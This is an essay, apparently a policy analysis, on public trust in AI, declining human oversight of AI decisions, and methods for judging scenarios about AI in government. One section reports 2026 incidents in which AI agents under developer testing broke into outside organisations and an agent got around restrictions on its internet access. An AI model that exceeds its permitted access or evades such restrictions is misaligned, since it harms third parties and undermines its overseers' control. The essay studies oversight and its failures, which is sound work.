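The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more reliable, that reliability will increase trust and the number of uses, and that adoption will follow. These assumptions link several of the drivers above, so a mistake in them could affect most of the 2026 scenarios.

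Gillespie and colleagues compared surveys of the same 17 countries taken in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and about two years later. AI became much more capable in that time, and the share of employees who said their organisation used it rose from 34 to 71 per cent. But people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of the countries, and more people worried about it. The two surveys used separate samples, so they show how opinion changed in the population, not in any particular person.

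Use of AI therefore grew without the rise in trust that was supposed to help increase it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience with AI taught people about its limits as well as its benefits. People may also use a tool they distrust because their employer provides it or their colleagues work faster with it.

The office allows for capable AI with low adoption, and it says that public trust could be one of the most important factors. The survey points to a different combination, high adoption with low trust. A ministry using the scenarios should consider that combination too, since people who distrust a system may still be subject to its decisions.

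Distrust doesn't necessarily make people check, either. Many respondents were wary of AI in general but accepted its output at work without evaluating it. A general opinion about AI may have little influence when someone wants to finish work and the answer looks fine.

Public refusal could still put pressure on organisations. Seventy per cent of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and four in five said they would be more willing to trust a system that had assurances such as human oversight, monitoring or independent checks. That gives organisations a commercial reason to offer oversight, but also to advertise oversight they mostly don't carry out, because customers can rarely tell the difference.

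### After the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents took several unauthorised actions outside their developers' systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers similar breaches, which occurred because Anthropic set up some of its tests incorrectly.

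Both developers then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to part of its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company stopped its external cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Both companies also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Bodkin and colleagues see these promises as evidence that competition can push developers towards safety as well as speed, but note that neither promise includes testing whether staff understand the AI's work.

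So incidents can restore checking, and fairly quickly. But these incidents were unusual because the victims were organisations that could investigate an intrusion, and the press took an interest. If an AI system wrongly refuses benefits to 300 people with a rare illness, each may assume that the refusal was correct, and there may never be an incident to respond to. The recent incidents also involved models not yet released to the public, so rules that apply only on release would have come too late.

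After the correction, ordinary users still did not have to approve every step. Anthropic made its automated check the default for many Claude Code users in August, and on 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In Claude Code, the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Developers were scrutinizing their most powerful models more closely while asking most users to approve fewer actions.

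### Decline, cycle or shift?

These changes could be part of a steady decline in checking or part of a cycle in which people relax and then correct themselves. People could also be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

An earlier Anthropic study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, bears most directly on the last possibility. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so more than 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

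This is weaker evidence of a shift in how people supervise than it first appears. Someone who must approve each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may also have been changing a default they never liked. Above all, the interruption rate does not measure how many serious mistakes users let through.

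In software, I think the evidence fits a shift in how work is checked better than a simple decline in checking. Users still reject many plans, and He and colleagues found that the developers they studied reviewed more changes than before. But a growing amount of work gets no human attention, and automated checks cover much of it. Whether people have kept effective control depends heavily on how good those checks are and whether anyone can tell when they fail.

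The evidence for a cycle is more limited. The pauses of 2026 followed the expected pattern of trouble and correction, but they involved only a few developers over a few months. A cycle also requires people who can resume checking when something goes wrong. If reviewers lose their skills during years with few incidents, the next incident may lead to new rules and many sign-offs but little effective review, and the cycle or shift would become a lasting decline in oversight.

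Outside software, it is too early to choose among the three. Medical experiments show that people can accept bad advice, but the experiments do not track whether doctors or caseworkers check less each year. An organisation could start to find out by planting known errors in its AI's work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and repeating this every few months. If people approved fewer steps but still caught the planted errors, their supervision would have changed but not worsened.

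## How do people decide that such a future is plausible?

Studies of programmers and doctors can show that people sometimes stop checking AI, but not what a tax office will do in 2040. Anyone who writes or assesses a scenario about that office needs another standard. Scenario writers mostly use plausibility, which means that a future could come about by a credible path, whatever its probability. For example, it is plausible that a particular minister will resign this month, but usually improbable.

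*Understanding "plausibility"* (2019), a paper on scenarios for emerging technologies, treats plausibility as necessary for a scenario but reports no consensus on what it means or how to assess it. According to *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), a scenario is plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable". The paper turns this standard into a set of indications and illustrates them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, object that planners have treated plausibility and probability as rivals for decades, to the point where schools of scenario planning differ over which to use. They favor methods that combine the two.

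### Four tests of one claim

People tend to judge a scenario's plausibility by asking whether it is internally consistent, whether a credible path leads to it from the present, whether anything like it has happened before, and whether its intended users will accept it. These tests give quite different results for the claim that by 2040, AI systems will make most government decisions about people and firms, and humans will rarely review them. Such decisions include those on benefit claims, tax bills, visas and building permits.

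A future in which AI systems operate with little oversight is internally consistent, since the more decisions AI makes, the harder it is for people to review them. Adding details can introduce conflicts. If the AI systems make many serious errors, newspapers report these errors freely and the public still trusts the systems, the writer needs to explain why. Cross-impact scoring can expose such conflicts, but a consistent scenario can still be implausible.

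A credible path is harder to find. Wide adoption of AI by governments is easy to imagine because software costs less than caseworkers, but the writer must also explain why courts, opposition parties and angry claimants fail to restore review over 14 years, when AI developers paused some of their work within weeks of the incidents of 2026. The most believable path is probably nominal oversight, in which the law keeps requiring an official's signature and officials keep signing. The later steps are also difficult to judge because people must decide what is plausible inside a world that somebody has already imagined, a problem the philosopher Nordmann calls "plausibility squared". For example, whether judges in 2038 would strike down an automated visa system depends on what judges are like in an invented country that has relied on AI for ten years.

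There is some precedent for systems operating with little oversight. Tax offices have long used computers to calculate bills without an official reading every return, although that software follows rules that someone wrote and can inspect. Review declined at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which is a precedent for the direction of change, but people there still reviewed about two in three changes. Judging plausibility by precedent also makes truly new developments seem less plausible, and scenarios are supposed to help people consider those. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by their own past experience.

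Whether people accept a scenario depends heavily on who presents it. At Mont Fleur, the other participants did not accept the Chinese Red Army story. *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* (2023) found that executives at Swiss energy companies could choose from a wide variety of scenarios but often used only a few, partly because they knew the publisher and its style of reporting. A senior civil servant might therefore accept the claim about 2040 from the Government Office for Science and dismiss the same claim from a novelist. Acceptance can also get mixed up with preference. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes an American project on nanotechnology that asked the public which futures they preferred and used the answers to refine its scenarios.

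### Five likely steps

A claim can pass all four tests and still be unlikely. Writers usually make the path more credible by adding steps, and each added step makes the story more convincing but less probable.

The chance that A and B both happen cannot exceed the chance that A happens, since A happens in every case where both do. This law of probability is called the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that lay people and experts often break it, a mistake they named the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher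 estimates, though its event was only one of the ways in which the first could happen. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

Suppose the story about 2040 has five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the mistake much less often when they count cases, so it helps to imagine 100 possible histories:

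| Step | Histories left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI becomes accurate enough for most public decisions | 80 |
| Governments use it for most of them | 64 |
| Parliaments drop the rule that an official must approve each decision | 51 |
| Agencies dismiss most of their reviewers | 41 |
| No scandal or court ruling brings review back before 2040 | 33 |

A reader who finds every step likely may conclude that the whole story is likely, when it happens in only about a third of the histories. The result is very sensitive to the probability guessed for each step. At 90 per cent a step, the story would happen in 59 of 100 histories, and at 60 per cent in only 8.

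The condition "if the earlier ones have happened" also matters, because parliaments are more likely to drop the approval rule once governments depend on AI. Multiplying chances estimated without that condition would probably give a figure that was too low.

### A family of similar futures

Scenario writers can reply that the story represents a range of similar futures, and that nobody expects it to come true exactly as written. A planner wants to know how likely it is that one of those futures will happen.

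This is a good reply, and we can use the same invented figures to estimate how much it helps. In about 13 of the 64 histories where governments use AI for most decisions, parliaments keep the approval rule, but officials might sign without reading. In another 10, parliaments drop the rule and agencies keep their reviewers, who might have far too much to read. If review lapses in half of these 23 or so histories, and nobody restores it in four-fifths of those cases, about nine histories join the original 33. The family then has a probability of 42 per cent.

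A family of scenarios can't be more likely than the conditions all its members share. Every member here needs accurate AI and wide use, so the total can't exceed 64. A writer could raise that limit by including scenarios in which governments use unreliable AI because it is cheap, as organisations do in one of the Canadian scenarios. But the writer needs to define in advance what belongs in the family, because widening it after every objection will eventually make it include almost any future that involves computers.

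Relying on the family of histories also means not relying on the details of any one history. A ministry that watched only for parliament to repeal the approval rule would miss the histories in which officials keep signing decisions they haven't read.

Sceptics can also misuse the arithmetic, making a future look improbable by splitting it into twenty steps and ignoring other ways it could come about. A 2040 in which officials still read most files also requires budgets to hold up, skilled staff to stay, and managers to resist faster software.

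Detail can even correct a mistake. The forecasters who considered only a break in diplomatic relations may have given too low an estimate because they had not thought of anything that would cause one, and the invasion story supplied a cause. The researcher Paul Schoemaker suggested that the effect of scenario planning might come from the conjunction fallacy, but *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023) notes that his 1993 experiments did not test this directly.

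### Should anyone put a number on it?

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five AI scenarios as out of scope in its 2026 report. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, does not go away when analysts collect more data or calculate probabilities. Assigning probabilities would also be difficult because the scenarios can overlap or follow one another. The five percentages would not have to add up to 100, and it would be hard to say what each one measured.

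Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and people cannot list outcomes they have not imagined. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds theoretical support for this approach in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised people would be if something happened. Several incompatible futures can all be unsurprising, so people do not have to divide a total probability of 100% among them.

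Some forecasters object that planners judge how likely scenarios are even when they are given no probabilities. A department with only an afternoon to spare will spend it on the scenario that seems most likely, and nobody can challenge that judgement because nobody has stated it. The Government Office for Science gives its readers some help with these judgements by saying that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated", which seems to count against Open Frontier, the scenario with the most competition.

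The closest experimental evidence comes from Derbyshire and colleagues, who showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and Covid deaths. They asked the participants to estimate a high and a low value for each, several months to a year ahead. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was roughly £75,000 for "probable", £90,000 for "plausible" and £190,000 for "surprising". The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant for house prices but not for Covid deaths, and a questionnaire showed that participants understood the two words in much the same way.

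If officials do the same, asking them for plausible futures will mostly produce probable ones. But the participants worked alone and online, and they were not experts in either subject. The experiment also did not test whether planners secretly rank finished scenarios. The forecasters' objection is believable, but I don't think anyone has shown it is true.

The Centre for Future Generations takes a middle position. In *The closing window for AI governance*, it asks governments to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections that can directly inform decision-making". These need not be probabilities of whole scenarios. For instance, the centre cites estimates that the computing used to train AI has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. It also calls futures without disruption "unlikely", but does not say how unlikely.

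Pairing narratives with probabilities for specific events seems more useful than giving each narrative a percentage or using no percentages. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that by 2035 some national benefits agency will decide most claims without a person reading them, and anyone could check the outcome in 2035. Forecasters should also say how much they know, because an estimate of 33 per cent based on five guesses deserves much less confidence than the same estimate based on a thousand similar cases.

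Planners often need only a rough estimate of the probability. Suppose an agency could keep a team that knows how to decide claims by hand, at a cost of £20 million through 2040. If oversight collapsed, the team would prevent £400 million of harm, so it is worth its cost if the chance of collapse is above 5 per cent. An official who puts that chance at 10 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 60 per cent can agree to pay. If the team cost £160 million, the threshold would be 40 per cent, and they would have to argue about the probability.

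### What experts expected before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed so that people could easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency*, which Pew published in 2023, reports that 56 per cent of the 540 technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists who answered said no and 44 per cent said yes. The sample was not random, so these figures describe only the people who replied.

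The respondents' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, expected humans to have little control because people "become pretty lazy when it comes to being vigilant over the technology." Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. Among the optimists, Marc Rotenberg, who runs a policy centre on AI, predicted that laws would set high standards for human oversight and require systems that fell short to be shut down. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, argued that people would be able to override most systems, and that companies could not sell systems that failed to improve people's lives.

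Rotenberg was partly right, since the EU passed such a law but has postponed the relevant duties. Atkinson's argument about sales is weaker for public decisions, because someone refused by a benefits agency cannot take the claim to a competitor. Jones's example reveals a gap in the question, which was about how designers would build the systems. An expert could answer yes and still expect people not to use the controls.

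Elon University has since run further rounds. In *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (Elon University, 2025), more than 300 experts expected mostly negative change in people's sense of agency by 2035. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), the university invited over 4,000 experts and 386 replied. Of these, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years, and 56 per cent thought that once AI was significantly more advanced, it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

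The 56 per cent matches the 2022 figure only by coincidence, because the questions were different. "Influence, guide or control" covers both an AI that recommends a film and one that refuses a visa. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those with strong worries may have been more likely to reply. The rounds show that many informed people take a future with little human control seriously, which helps the claim about 2040 pass the test of acceptance but doesn't establish how likely that future is.

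### Seeming reasonable and telling a good story

People who want colleagues to take them seriously may leave out futures that sound extreme. British energy planning is an example. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 80 energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009 with what happened. Energy demand fell from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022, and only one scenario had explored a level that low. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, also more than most scenarios had allowed for. Many scenarios included large-scale carbon capture at coal plants, but Britain built no such plants and stopped burning coal for electricity.

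Ten energy and climate experts discussed the reasons for the scenarios' errors at a workshop in February 2026. Several said that government departments had commissioned many of the studies and shaped their assumptions. Scenario developers also tended to treat present habits as neutral and any departure from them as political, so a future with less flying looked like campaigning rather than analysis, while one with more flying did not. One modeller partly disagreed, saying it had been perfectly reasonable to expect carbon capture to work because its components were already in use. The experts were judging in hindsight, and the only scenario that got demand right came from the Tyndall Centre, where Gharde and colleagues work. But ordinary uncertainty should have produced errors in both directions, and the actual errors mostly favoured technologies that fitted the existing economy.

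The same pressure could affect AI scenarios at both extremes. A ministry may not want to commission a story in which its own officials no longer understand its decisions. This may be one reason such futures tend to come up late, as one did in Piedmont. A ministry may also dismiss a future with much less AI than today as too backward, and the UK set contains no such future.

Vivid writing can cause the opposite mistake, leading people to accept a weak scenario. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anticipating futures* that stories about the future work by placing the audience inside them, and that other people can take over a story or change its purpose once it is public. In the Canadian comic about the woman looking for a flat, the reader remembers her brother. Including him makes the software's mistake easy to understand, but it isn't evidence of how often software makes that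 mistake. Long narratives such as AI 2027 contain hundreds of details like this.

A group could deal with the two problems at different times. It could first ask for surprising futures, since that word drew out much more extreme answers than "plausible" did in the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues. It could then reduce each story to a list of causes, with no characters or dialogue, and give the list to people who have not read the story. If they don't believe that the courts would stay silent for 14 years, the writing probably made that claim convincing in the story.

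## Does it matter who takes part?

A group can only judge the futures somebody proposes, and people tend to propose futures that resemble their own lives. When researchers asked Americans to write stories about chatbots, almost half were about everyday private life and hardly any were about politics or law. An exercise on unsupervised AI therefore needs people who would notice checks disappearing and have a reason to object.

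Organisers have tried professionals, members of the public, role-players who make decisions in an invented crisis, and AI systems that simulate thousands of participants. These groups produce different futures, but they have usually had different tasks too, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of participants matters.

### Journalists and technologists

Most participants in AI in Journalism Futures were current or former journalists, or people in closely related jobs. The organisers tried to recruit people from technology companies and mostly failed, but their attempts led to about 20 detailed conversations with technologists before applications closed. The journalists' scenarios mostly extended the present, and Caswell and Fang came away thinking that technologists were better at imagining fundamental changes to the news.

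One explanation is that technologists are less immersed in the existing news business and have less to lose if it disappears, though Caswell and Fang offer this cautiously and call the evidence anecdotal. Journalists also had only 300 words, in a competition that most entrants would lose, while technologists could talk at length to an interested organiser. People at the workshop said that conversations about AI and journalism were more radical in private, so the journalists might also have offered bolder ideas in a private conversation.

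The groups also judged the future differently. Journalists mostly asked who would gain or lose power, while technologists talked about what AI could do for audiences and society. Either focus could lead people to overlook a loss of oversight. A journalist might ask which company owns the system but not whether anyone there understands it, and a technologist might count the disappearance of human checks as a saving.

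Recruiting more technologists might not have been enough to change the result. Six of the seven outside judges who helped choose the winning entries worked for news organisations or bodies that support journalism. If judges and entrants share the same assumptions, entrants may be less likely to submit a strange entry and judges less likely to choose it.

After the workshop, the organisers spoke to about 25 participants and received written feedback from another ten. Nearly all were positive, and many said the structure had kept the discussion specific. Some wanted a third day for open conversation. Many said the presentations to the whole workshop had left out the more daring ideas from the small groups, so the final scenarios may not include everything the participants imagined.

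Participants particularly noticed the lack of experts on policy and regulation and of people from technology companies. One compared the workshop to asking a fifteenth-century scribe what printing would do to society, and thought that a group made up mainly of independent creators in their twenties would have seen things differently. Caswell and Fang largely agree. They also regret putting "journalism" in the project's name, because it encouraged old assumptions and perhaps some defensiveness. A name can affect who applies as well as what they write. For example, a workshop on "the future of casework" would probably attract caseworkers, while one on "efficient public services" might attract people who want to replace caseworkers.

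The shortage of regulators may have mattered most for the scenarios about oversight. Caswell and Fang noticed that participants often proposed a single vague solution, such as regulation or better public understanding of AI, which sometimes ended a discussion too early. Someone with experience inspecting companies could have asked who would carry out inspections, what they could demand to see, and what would happen if a company refused.

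### What members of the public write

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of EU countries to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and offered £11 plus a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories. Diakopoulos was also a judge for AI in Journalism Futures.

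They collected 156 stories and removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two signs of AI use or haste. The remaining 119 came from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 technology developers.

All three groups wrote about lost jobs, false information and a more divided society, and nearly every story involved a decline in the quality of news. News consumers wrote more about mental health and no longer knowing what to trust, while content creators focused on the quality of the work.

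Only a few stories dealt with the relationship between people and machines. Some news consumers described machines acting autonomously, and some technology developers described people losing control of AI. None of the content creators wrote about either problem or about over-reliance on AI. This is consistent with Piedmont, where a group with many journalists was late to consider a scenario about uncontrolled AI.

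However, this difference could easily be due to chance. If 5 per cent of writers in every group were inclined to raise the subject, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance (0.95^41) that none of 41 content creators would do so.

The instructions also complicate the comparison. People in a trial run had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, so the researchers told participants to write about characters from their own group. Programmers therefore wrote about programmers, who are much more likely to be in a position to lose control of an AI system than someone reading the news. Journalists might also have raised loss of control if they had written about programmers.

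Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, gave 106 people in the United States more freedom. Participants could write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots, and then had to explain why those effects mattered to them. The stories contained these kinds of effect, and one story could contain several:

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| **For individuals** | 47 stories | 40 stories |
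| **For society** | 5 stories | 26 stories |

People could easily imagine a chatbot helping them to lose weight, find a partner or get through a bad time, but few imagined it improving society. Some expected people to become dependent on chatbots and stop thinking for themselves, and one feared that "we won't need to use our own brains anymore." Fifty-one of the stories were about private daily life and 21 about business, but only three were about the law and two about politics. Participants were asked about personal chatbots and had little reason to write about benefits offices, so a ministry could not learn much from their stories about how people would react to an AI system that refused them benefits.

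The study also illustrates how hard it is to show that background affects what people imagine. White participants were more likely to describe harms (59 per cent, against 44 per cent of the others), but this was the only statistically significant association among the 18 that Kieslich and colleagues tested (nine characteristics, each against good and bad effects). Even if none of the characteristics mattered, 18 independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers say that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

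Both studies were open only to people who spoke fluent English and used an online research platform. These requirements probably excluded many of the people who would struggle most with an automated benefits office.

### How much say participants have

Participants can do anything from choosing between finished scenarios to running the whole exercise. In their review of 59 computing papers, Barnett and colleagues use four levels of participation that other researchers had developed for AI design:

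| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on options that others wrote | 21 |
| Include | Change the researchers' options in ways that affect the outcome | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Shape the whole process and have authority over the outcome | 5 |
| No participation | – | 3 |

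In more than a third of the papers, participants could only react to the scenarios. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at the lowest level of participation. In the five papers at the highest level, people without relevant professional training wrote all the scenarios. In one of those five, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what technology they would want there.

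Suppose researchers show benefit claimants four futures for the benefits office and ask which is worst. The claimants might choose the one with the fewest human checks. They could not easily explain that checks make little difference to them because the appeals phone line is always busy. If they controlled the exercise, they could make appeals its main subject, or ask why the office refuses so many claims.

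The review covers only one digital library. Its levels describe how the research was done, so participants could own a workshop completely and still have no influence on the ministry that buys the software.

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to propose remedies for harms that the researchers had chosen themselves. The ten harms came from AI in the media and included loss of control and over-reliance on AI. The researchers illustrated them with stories by the language model GPT-4. Forty Americans read some of the stories and proposed actions to address the harms and who should take them. Another 86 people rated the 228 proposals that remained after the researchers merged duplicates.

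The first group assigned 27 per cent of the proposals to government, more than to anyone else. But among the five proposals that the second group gave the highest priority for each harm, news publishers were responsible for 36 per cent and government for only 10 per cent. The second group favoured fact-checking, labels on AI content and education, and put outright bans and strict limits near the bottom.

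Only one proposal in the list would have required technology companies to get users' consent before training personalisation systems, yet raters rated it among the highest priorities for preventing loss of control. Organisers who kept only the most frequent ideas would have discarded it. The same could happen to an unusual card in affinity mapping.

Experts still decided a lot. One of the researchers replaced three of the ten harms with others that seemed easier to address through policy, including over-reliance on AI. The team also removed proposals that no policy could carry out, such as families encouraging time off and talking about the major news together. This narrowed the answers, but without the researcher's change to the list, participants would have had no story about over-reliance to respond to.

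### Making the decision yourself

The writer of a scenario can give every character good judgement. In a role-play, participants make the decisions themselves, with little time and incomplete information, and then deal with the results in the next round.

Suppose five people play the head of a benefits agency, a minister, an AI supplier, a union official and a lawyer for claimants. There are 40,000 claims waiting, and the minister wants them all decided within three months. The agency head has promised that a caseworker will read every refusal. The supplier offers to clear the backlog if caseworkers read only one refusal in ten. The facilitator privately tells the supplier that its system performs badly on rare illnesses, and gives everyone ten minutes to agree.

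The person playing the head of the agency may have said that morning that no agency should ever accept such an offer. If that person now accepts it, the group learns how the agency lost its oversight and what seemed like a good reason at the time. People describing an end state in 2040 can easily leave both out. The group also learns that the supplier withheld information that might have changed the decision.

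In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argued for using role play to explore possible futures and to train AI developers and policy staff. They had already tested their game at more than 30 events. In Intelligence Rising, which grew out of this work, participants play governments and AI companies that compete to develop powerful AI.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played over four years. Races between players tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These lessons come from the experience of the facilitators, who helped produce the events they were observing.

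A game's rules can also determine its result. Suppose the benefits game lasts six rounds and the agency loses three points in each round that it reads every refusal, or 18 in total. If it stops reading them, it avoids that loss but risks a scandal, which can happen only once and deducts 30 points. With a 5 per cent chance of scandal in each round, the chance over the whole game is about 26 per cent and the expected loss is about 8 points, so a player who wants to win will stop reading refusals. If the designer sets the chance at 20 per cent a round, the expected loss rises to about 22 points, and the same player will keep reading them. A finding that "players usually abandoned oversight" would therefore mostly reflect the designer's guess about scandals.

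Players may also take risks that real officials would avoid, because their jobs and reputations aren't at stake. A role-play can reproduce time pressure and bargaining, but not the fear of a public inquiry. So players' explanations for their choices are probably more useful than a count of how often they gave up checking the AI systems.

### A thousand participants from one model

In 2025, Caswell repeated the 2024 project AI in Journalism Futures with AI agents instead of people, to show the news industry how capable the agents had become. An agent mode of ChatGPT created 1,000 invented personalities and 20 "digital twins" of real people. It then went through the same steps as the original project, from the first short scenarios to the final report. People wrote the 12 prompts, with considerable help from another AI model, and submitted them in order.

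Caswell published the first result without choosing among several attempts, and warns that the report contains errors and invented material. The agent also wrote the report's critique of the project's design. Unlike the people who took part in 2024, the 1,000 personalities could not dispute the account of what they had said or object if it left out their best ideas.

The number of simulated participants is less impressive than it sounds, because one system produced all of them. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information a group's average contains when its members' answers resemble one another. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, then n participants are worth about as much as

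n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the correlation among the simulated personalities were 0.1, which is an invented figure. The 1,000 of them would then be worth about ten independent participants, and creating another million would add almost nothing. The formula applies equally to people. Sixty journalists with the same correlation would be worth about nine independent participants, so a few people from other professions could add more than another sixty journalists. Scenario exercises look for a range of ideas and not for an average, so this is only a rough guide, but people who think alike will also tend to miss the same things.

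#### Stories without anyone who fights back

Prompts can also exclude behaviour that matters for oversight. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used a language model to write stories of about 300 words on the harms of AI in news media, much like those the EU residents had written. The prompt prohibited resolving the harms, proposing new policies or having characters reflect on what the story meant.

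These restrictions made sense because the researchers wanted to study the effect of policies separately. But many of the EU residents who wrote stories added a remedy before anyone had asked for one, often a brave journalist who exposes false stories or joins forces with others. They may have been following a familiar plot. Even so, their stories included people who noticed a problem and tried to correct it, and a scenario about the loss of oversight has to show what happens to such people. A planner who used only the AI's stories might conclude that nobody would resist, when the prompt had made resistance unlikely to appear in them.

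AI can also take the place of the people who judge scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, wanted to compare combinations of the public's earlier proposals. Political manipulation alone had 31 proposals, which allow more than two billion combinations, far too many for people to read about. A language model therefore rewrote each story as if a given set of proposals were in force, and a model adjusted to match earlier ratings by the public scored the result. The method gives each set an overall value:

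F = αM − βC + γD

M is the predicted fall in perceived harm, C is the cost as the researchers judged it, and D is how strongly members of the public supported the proposals. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each counts.

Whoever sets the weights in the formula decides whether the public's ratings determine the result. For example, suppose two invented proposals are scored from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and cost is subtracted from the total. Labels on AI content score 0.3 for reducing harm, 0.1 for cost and 0.9 for public support, while independent audits score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. If all the weights are 1, labels score higher, by 1.1 to 0.5. If the weight on reducing harm rises to 5, audits score higher, by 2.9 to 2.3, even though the public's ratings are the same. The formula at least makes the choice of weights visible, whereas a workshop organiser who ignores a participant's idea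 may leave no record of it.

The simulated judge also accepted almost every story. The method was meant to reject cases in which a story scored below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, but this happened less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The stories may all have been believable, but most facilitators would be suspicious of a workshop in which nobody ever called a story implausible. The researchers say that such simulations should support decision-makers without replacing them, and that people need to check the results. They also warn that language models are better at predicting averages than at representing particular groups, especially marginalised ones.

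That weakness is serious for a scenario about oversight, because a simulation could represent the average claimant well and still miss the people the system fails, such as those with a rare illness.

Some participants had already used AI in these exercises without being invited to. Fewer than ten of the 880 entrants to AI in Journalism Futures said that they had used it to write their stories, but the organisers suspected that many more had. In the American chatbot study, a detection tool flagged 16 writers, and 14 of them withdrew when the researchers challenged them. Such tools make mistakes, and some of the 14 may have withdrawn only to avoid an argument. But organisers who recruit people online can no longer assume that each story contains its writer's own ideas.

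### What a stake in the outcome adds

People who will have to live with a decision often know things that others don't. A claimant may know that the office's letters arrive after the deadline for an appeal, and a caseworker may know which files nobody reads on a Friday afternoon. A simulated claimant can repeat what people have written about such problems, but many of these problems have never been written down.

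A stake also gives people a reason to keep objecting. A union official whose members will take the blame for the system's mistakes has good reason to keep asking who will have time to read the files. Someone earning £11 for a story can move on to the next task. An AI agent can object if told to, but it has nothing to lose by giving in.

People with a stake can also apply what they thought about after the exercise ends. A manager who has spent two days defending human checks may go back and review how the office uses them. Ross and Ross got scores for their model by simulating their expert panel, but no experts returned to work having thought about the subject.

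But a stake can also distort people's judgement. The journalists in Piedmont thought a great deal about losing power, and Caswell and Fang urge the industry to avoid motivated reasoning about its own value. A caseworker has an interest in believing that human review works, and a supplier in believing that it doesn't. Outsiders may be better at questioning both. This is a reason to combine people with opposing interests, and perhaps to let an AI system suggest extra objections, since a bad suggestion takes only a few minutes to consider.

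### A fairer comparison

None of these studies varied only the participants, so none can show that who takes part changes the future they produce. The journalists and technologists had different formats, the EU writers had different main characters, and the AI agents took part a year after the people, when much more had been written about AI. Most participants had also volunteered, and journalists who enter a competition about AI may be quite different from those who don't.

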